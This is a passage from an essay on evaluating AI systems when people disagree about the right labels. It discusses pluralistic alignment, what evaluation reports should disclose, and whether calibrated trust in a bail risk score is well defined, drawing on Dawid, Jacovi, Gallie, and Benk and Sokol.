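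Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to train models that serve people with different values. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three forms. In the case of the dying father, a model could set out the reasonable arguments for telling him and for staying silent. It could adapt to values that the woman or her community has stated. Or it could match the spread of opinion in a population, so that if 70% of people would advise silence, it advises silence 70% of the time.

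If a model presents a range of reasonable views, somebody has to decide which arguments are reasonable enough to include, and a person in distress may not want a survey of opinion. A model that adapts to users' values may tell them what they want to hear, and if it guesses their values from their race or religion, it may stereotype them. A model that matches the spread of opinion is useful for predicting survey results, but if it gives advice this way, two people in the same position could get opposite answers by chance. Matching opinion also suits only questions without a factual answer, and people don't always agree on which questions those are.

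The right labels depend on how the developer has chosen to have the model handle disagreement. A model that sets out several views needs raters who hold each view and can say whether the model represents their view fairly. A model that adapts to a community needs raters from that community. For a model that matches a population's views, survey answers from that population are the natural comparison.

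*Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis on evaluation, proposes describing the range of values in a model's answers instead of grading the model. It compares the answers with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. The resulting profile can show that a model's answers are closer to American opinion than to opinion elsewhere, which is useful to a company that hadn't noticed. But the company can't determine from the profile whether to change the model, and people's own opinions about a topic such as divorce aren't necessarily what they want a chatbot to say about it.

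### What should an evaluation report?

An evaluation can't remove the value judgements from its labels, but it can let readers see how much the result depends on them. That requires four kinds of information:

- **Who labelled the replies.** For people, this means how many there were, how the company recruited them and which relevant groups they came from. For a judge model, it means the version and the instructions.
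- **What rule they followed.** Readers need the actual definition, and they need to know whether raters had to pick one answer or could choose every reasonable one.
- **How far they agreed.** The figures should include agreement within and between groups, with a correction for chance.
- **How the ranking changes under other reasonable labels.** Rescoring the same replies is usually cheap once the company has kept the individual ratings.

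Buyers often care most about how models rank. Suppose a company compares three models on 1,000 requests for moral advice. The table uses invented figures to show the share of each model's replies that count as acceptable under each of four rules.

| Rule for an acceptable reply | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most raters chose "acceptable" when forced | 81% | 78% | 64% |
| Most raters found "acceptable" a reasonable answer | 86% | 90% | 70% |
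| Most religious raters chose "acceptable" when forced | 74% | 79% | 61% |
| Most non-religious raters chose "acceptable" when forced | 85% | 77% | 66% |

Model A leads by three points in the top row, but with 1,000 replies per model, chance alone could explain that gap, and model B leads under two of the other rules. A company that published only the top row would therefore give a misleading picture. Model C comes last under every rule, by at least 11 points, so a buyer can confidently reject it for this kind of advice without settling any argument about religion or doubtful cases. To choose between A and B, the buyer has to decide whose judgement matters for the people who will use the model.

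## Is calibrated trust still well defined without an agreed label?

A buyer choosing between models A and B can see how each performs under several rules, but a judge setting bail usually sees only one number. Suppose that score is 0.3, the court has already released 1,000 people with the same score, and police rearrested 300 of them within two years.

| New arrest within two years | People |
|---|---|
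| For violence | 60 |
| For theft | 90 |
| For drug possession or driving without a licence | 150 |
| None | 700 |

The score is calibrated to arrests, but it is less clear whether the judge's trust in it can be calibrated, because people disagree about what the score should predict. There are at least five answers. To be calibrated, her trust might have to match the hidden truth, a named label, the spread of reasonable judgements, or the quality of the process behind the label. A fifth answer is that calibration is the wrong aim.

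### What calibration asks of a forecaster

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) applies the definition of calibration to a weather forecaster who gives a daily probability of rain. In the long run, it should rain on 30% of the days for which he says 30%. Checking this requires only a record of whether it rained each day. Nobody has to know the "true" probability of rain on a given day, or even believe that there is one.

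Dawid also allowed an auditor to check any subset of days, such as days after a storm, if the rule for choosing them uses only information available beforehand. A coherent forecaster is one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability. Dawid proved that such a forecaster, if told each outcome before making the next forecast, must be certain of being calibrated on any such subset in the long run. This troubled him, because real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and someone certain of their own calibration can't learn from evidence against it. He concluded that forecasters should modify or discard their own probabilities when these conflict with reality, as people do with a statistical system.

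A court learns about arrests but not about undetected crimes. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, report that without feedback on outcomes, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if she regards them as independent. Undetected crimes fail the independence condition, because if the judge overestimates how many reoffenders the police catch, her estimates for all 1,000 defendants will be too low.

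Calibration to actual crime is still well defined, since each person either commits another crime or doesn't. The court just can't check it.

### Trust should match the hidden truth

If the judge's aim is to prevent crime, her trust should match how well the score predicts crime, and arrests matter only as evidence of it. As with undiagnosed diabetes, the records can put bounds on the true rate. If the police arrest 60 to 75% of reoffenders and never arrest anyone by mistake, a score of 0.3 that is calibrated to arrests means a 40 to 50% chance of reoffending.

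Even with a complete record of crimes, she wouldn't know this defendant's risk. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, criticises the common claim that a score calibrated within groups "means the same thing" for everyone who gets it. Each person belongs to many groups. Suppose 40% of the 1,000 people reoffended, but the figure was 60% for those under 25 and 15% for women. The defendant is a 22-year-old woman, and the score's calibration doesn't show which figure applies to her. Developers can't solve this by calibrating the score within every group, because for any imperfect predictor one can define a group that contains only the people it gets wrong.

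This is the reference class problem, which is much older than AI. One reply is to give up the idea that an individual has a true risk, but keep the idea that a group has a true rate. *The calibration question* (1984) argues that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to the probability of any single event, and treats calibration as a feature of a forecaster's whole body of opinion. Trust in a system is likewise calibrated across many cases. A judge who will see hundreds of defendants with this score needs to know how many would reoffend if she released them all, and that number exists even if no single defendant has a true risk of 0.4. She still shouldn't tell any one of them that their personal risk is 40%.

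Aiming at the hidden truth makes most sense when the label is a faulty record of a definite fact, such as an illness that a doctor missed or a burglary that went undetected. It doesn't help decide whether a joke about religion is toxic if there is no fact for the label to get wrong.

### Trust is always relative to a named label

Someone who doubts that anyone will ever measure undetected crime can make a more modest claim, such as that about 30% of people with this score had a new arrest on record in this county within two years. A clerk could check this. The details are worth stating because a label can depend on steps that users never hear about. Högberg and colleagues cite a case in which undocumented processing had made a public collection of MRI scans artificially easy to work with, and a model's performance dropped by 47% on newly collected scans.

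In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) build a general theory of trust on this idea. In their account, a person trusts a model if she believes it will uphold a particular contract and accepts the risk that it won't. The contract specifies what the model should do, such as predict correctly, protect privacy or not discriminate by race. They insist that people make the contract explicit.

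Believing that a model will keep its contract isn't enough for appropriate trust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that this belief may have nothing to do with how trustworthy the model is. Jacovi and colleagues therefore call trust warranted only if the model's ability to keep the contract causes it. Researchers can test this by making the model worse and checking whether users trust it less. If they don't, they may be responding to a polished interface.

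Naming the contract ends some arguments. A journalist who calls a tool inaccurate may mean that it predicts crimes poorly, while the vendor who defends it may mean that it predicts arrests well. Once both explain what they mean, they may find that they agree on both points.

The remaining problem is choosing the contract. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that testing a model on data assumes that the labels are correct and that the measure of success represents the contract. They also note that each formal measure of fairness captures a different aspect of it, and no solution satisfies them all. Their test for warranted trust also depends on correct labels. To find out whether a judge's trust in a score as a predictor of crime is warranted, researchers would have to make the score worse at predicting crime, but with only arrest records, they couldn't tell whether they had succeeded.

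It also matters who defines the contract. In *Trust in AI* (2022), the person deciding whether to trust the model defines it. Bail scores rarely work that way. A company chooses the label, but the county that buys the tool, the judge who reads the score, and the defendant who is released or jailed might each have defined the contract differently.

The main objection to relying on a named label is that a model can keep its contract perfectly and still mislead people, as an accurate forecast of medical costs does when a doctor wants to know who is ill. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, suggests a way to choose better labels. Höltgen accepts that defining an event involves value judgements, even when the event is rain, but argues that calibration is useful only across events that one cares about equally. The argument starts from a broad definition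 of calibration. For any finite set of predictions $p_i$ and outcomes $y_i$, with $y_i = 1$ if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the predictions are calibrated if

$$\sum_i p_i = \sum_i y_i.$$

Calibrated predictions show how many events will happen but not which ones. A person needs only the number if the events matter equally to her. Höltgen proves that if predictions are calibrated separately on each set of outcomes she values equally, the total value she expects equals the total she will get.

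The judge cares about some of the 300 arrests more than others. Suppose, taking the arrests at face value, that she considers a violent crime ten times as bad as a theft and ignores the drug and licence offences. By her weighting, the 1,000 people did as much harm as 60 × 10 + 90 = 690 thefts. In another county, 1,000 people with the same score might also have 300 arrests, but only 20 for violence and 90 for theft, which is equivalent to 290 thefts. The score is equally well calibrated in both counties, so she can't use it to tell which one has the more serious problem, but she could with separate scores for violence and theft.

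That gives the county a reason to prefer some labels to others, but only after somebody has decided how bad each crime is. Naming the label is most useful when the record is accurate but measures something different from what its readers assume. Sometimes the record does measure what the reader needs, as when a sheriff wants to know how many people will be back in jail.

### Trust should match the spread of reasonable judgements

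Better records won't show which crimes are serious enough to justify holding someone before trial. Suppose 40% of the county's residents would count any new arrest as a failure of bail, 20% would count only theft and violence, and 40% would count only violence. The failure rate for the same 1,000 people is then 30%, 15% or 6%. Averaging these figures, weighted by support, gives about 17%, which isn't the failure rate under any group's definition. It would be more honest to report all three figures and how many people favour each, much as distribution-based measures do for disputed comments.

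Some disagreements of this kind may be permanent. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, imagines a championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no referees. The champions are whichever team plays best. One team relies on speed, another on direction and another on spin, and each team's supporters insist that theirs are the true champions. Their reasons sometimes win people over, but no general principle settles which team plays best.

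Gallie thought that art, democracy and social justice were like this. One person may think democracy chiefly means that a majority can remove the government, another that any citizen can reach high office, and a third that people take part in politics at every level. He gave seven conditions for such a concept:

1. It praises some achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can rank those parts in different orders of importance.
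4. What counts as success can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept, and has some understanding of their criteria.
6. All sides trace the concept back to an example whose authority they accept.
7. Competition between them plausibly helps to sustain or develop what they admire in that example.

The last two conditions exclude concepts that are merely confused, where people use one word for two things and could stop arguing by using two words. Justice in bail decisions probably meets the conditions. Toxicity may not, since calling something toxic condemns it rather than praises it, and the concept has no obvious founding example. Some arguments about toxic comments might disappear if platforms asked separately about threats, insults and swearing. *When I say essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026) emphasises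 that disagreement over concepts that do qualify isn't a fault that sharper definitions or better data could fix.

Gallie also warned that praise can look like prediction. We expect a man we call wise to act wisely, but we call him wise because he meets a standard, not because of what we can predict about him. Similarly, "safe to release" is partly a forecast, which later events can test, and partly a judgement that the risk is low enough, which no later event can show to be right or wrong.

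Counting opinions doesn't show which ones are reasonable, though. In the imaginary championship, everyone may agree that one team has the largest and loudest following, but the other teams' supporters don't accept that this makes it the best. Some residents surveyed about bail may also be prejudiced or careless.

Gallie's paper contains a partial reply. He argued that evidence can have real force even for people it fails to convert, and can justify a waverer in changing sides. This suggests a rough test, under which a judgement is included if its holders can give reasons that their opponents take seriously. The test would at least exclude people who click at random, but it would be hard to apply to thousands of annotators. Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, also notes that the obscurity of Gallie's thesis has led to diverging interpretations.

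Reporting the spread is the right approach to labels with no single correct value, such as verdicts on the joke about religion. It would be a strange way to handle the arrests, because a third of residents could be wrong about whether the police arrested a man.

### Trust should rest on how people made the label

A court must either release a defendant or detain them, even when people disagree about the right answer. Those people may still agree on a fair way to reach one. On this view, the judge should ask who made the labels, under what rules, and whether the people affected can challenge them. Högberg and colleagues count who makes and validates labels among the choices that shape a ground truth. Jacovi and colleagues' contracts can cover such matters too, since they draw on European guidelines that include auditing and redress. For the bail score, the judge would want to know whether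 dismissed arrests count and whether a defendant can have a mistaken arrest removed.

A fair process can still produce a misleading record. Suppose 24 of the 300 arrests were mistakes, and 400 of the 1,000 people actually reoffended. If everyone wrongly arrested gets their record corrected, the recorded rate falls from 30% to 27.6%. Every correction is right and the data contain fewer errors, but the recorded rate is now further from the true rate of 40%, because people challenge wrongful arrests and nobody challenges missed ones.

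Defenders of this approach can reply that a good process also looks for errors nobody complains about, for example through random audits. They can add that accuracy isn't the only aim, because a man with someone else's arrest on his record deserves a correction whatever its effect on average accuracy.

That second point is a good reason to have appeals, but not to believe a forecast. Calibrated trust concerns how well a system does its task, so the process matters only to the extent that better procedures produce better labels. The process matters most when the label is itself a ruling, such as a moderator's decision under a platform's written rule. In that case, a careful decision that has survived an appeal may be the closest thing available to a right answer.

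### Is calibration the wrong aim?

Benk and Sokol argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (October 2026) that researchers apply calibrated trust to many decisions it doesn't suit. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog with a storm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. We could know whether the hiker trusted the tool to the right degree and still know little about whether the decision was good.

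Benk and Sokol identify three things that calibration presupposes:

- **A judge of correctness.** A map can show which path is shorter, but the hiker has no way to establish which one would avoid an injury. A court has the same problem with the defendants it jails.
- **A stable reference point.** Using an AI can change a person's beliefs, preferences or goals, and so change the standard by which she judges its advice. A judge who sees scores every day might gradually come to regard 0.3 as an acceptable risk because the tool labels it "low".
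- **A fixed decision frame.** The hiker could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone more experienced. A judge might be able to order supervision or adjourn the hearing to learn more, even if the tool was designed for a choice between jail and release.

Benk and Sokol think calibration works for what decision theorists call small-world problems, in which people know the possible states and options. In large-world problems, people can't list all the possibilities or haven't settled what they want. The hard part is then often structuring the decision, and Benk and Sokol want AI to help with that and with choosing a strategy. One strategy is to delegate by following an AI's advice, but a person can also adopt a rule or proceed in small steps.

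The hiking story doesn't fully support their case. The hiker needed a safe path, and the tool had only identified a short one. Jacovi and colleagues could say that the tool's contract covered distance but not safety, and that the tool met it. That explanation is compatible with calibrated trust, but it doesn't cover the option of waiting for the fog to clear.

A broader reply is that researchers should first state decision problems properly. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) require an experiment that judges people's decisions to specify the possible states of the world, the available actions, the relation between those states and the information people receive, and a rule for scoring the results. Researchers can then work out the best decision for someone with that information. For example, taking an umbrella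 on a day that turns out dry isn't a mistake if the forecast made it the better choice.

By this standard, much of the research on AI-assisted decisions falls short. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies, 39 of which set tasks that their framework covers. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only ten gave participants enough information to work out the best decision in at least one version of the experiment.

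Suppose a county gives the judge a score of −1 for jailing someone who wouldn't have reoffended, −2 for releasing someone who does, and 0 otherwise. If *q* is the chance of reoffending, her average score is −2*q* for releasing the defendant and −(1 − *q*) for jailing them, so she should release the defendant if *q* is less than one third. At *q* = 0.3, she should release the defendant. But if 0.3 is only the chance of an arrest and the chance of reoffending is 0.4, she should jail the defendant.

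The formal statement is useful because it shows exactly how much depends on the label. However, someone still has to choose the values −1 and −2, and the statement doesn't supply the missing facts about crime. Hullman and colleagues themselves require a ground truth that researchers can identify.

Benk and Sokol answer that such methods work only once people have settled what the decision problem is. They make this point about Guo and colleagues' measure of reliance, which uses the same kind of decision theory. They welcome the finding that so many experiments are underspecified but reject what Hullman and colleagues conclude from it. Hullman and colleagues say that anyone who contests the standard of decision theory should defend another with equal rigour, and that researchers who only explore the range of people's values shouldn't claim that anyone decided badly. Benk and Sokol think these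 requirements would exclude the decisions of most interest.

They are right that a scoring rule can't reveal an option that nobody listed, but they haven't provided an equally rigorous alternative. They would judge a decision by how well its structure represents the person's goals and whether the strategy was appropriate, but someone has to assess those too. They admit that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice successful after a head injury. They also don't claim that trust is irrelevant. A judge who has considered all her options still needs to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend under each one.

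Their criticism is strongest when people haven't settled the question that the label is supposed to answer. The woman whose father is dying may need to work out what she owes him before anyone can rate advice on what to tell him. In the bail case, the criticism applies to the list of options. Suppose the defendant's chance of reoffending is 0.4 if the judge releases her without supervision, but 0.25 under supervision that costs almost nothing. Under the county's scoring rule, the expected loss is 0.8 for unsupervised release, 0.6 for jail and 0.5 for supervised release. A judge whose trust in the score was perfectly calibrated would still jail the defendant if nobody had mentioned supervision.
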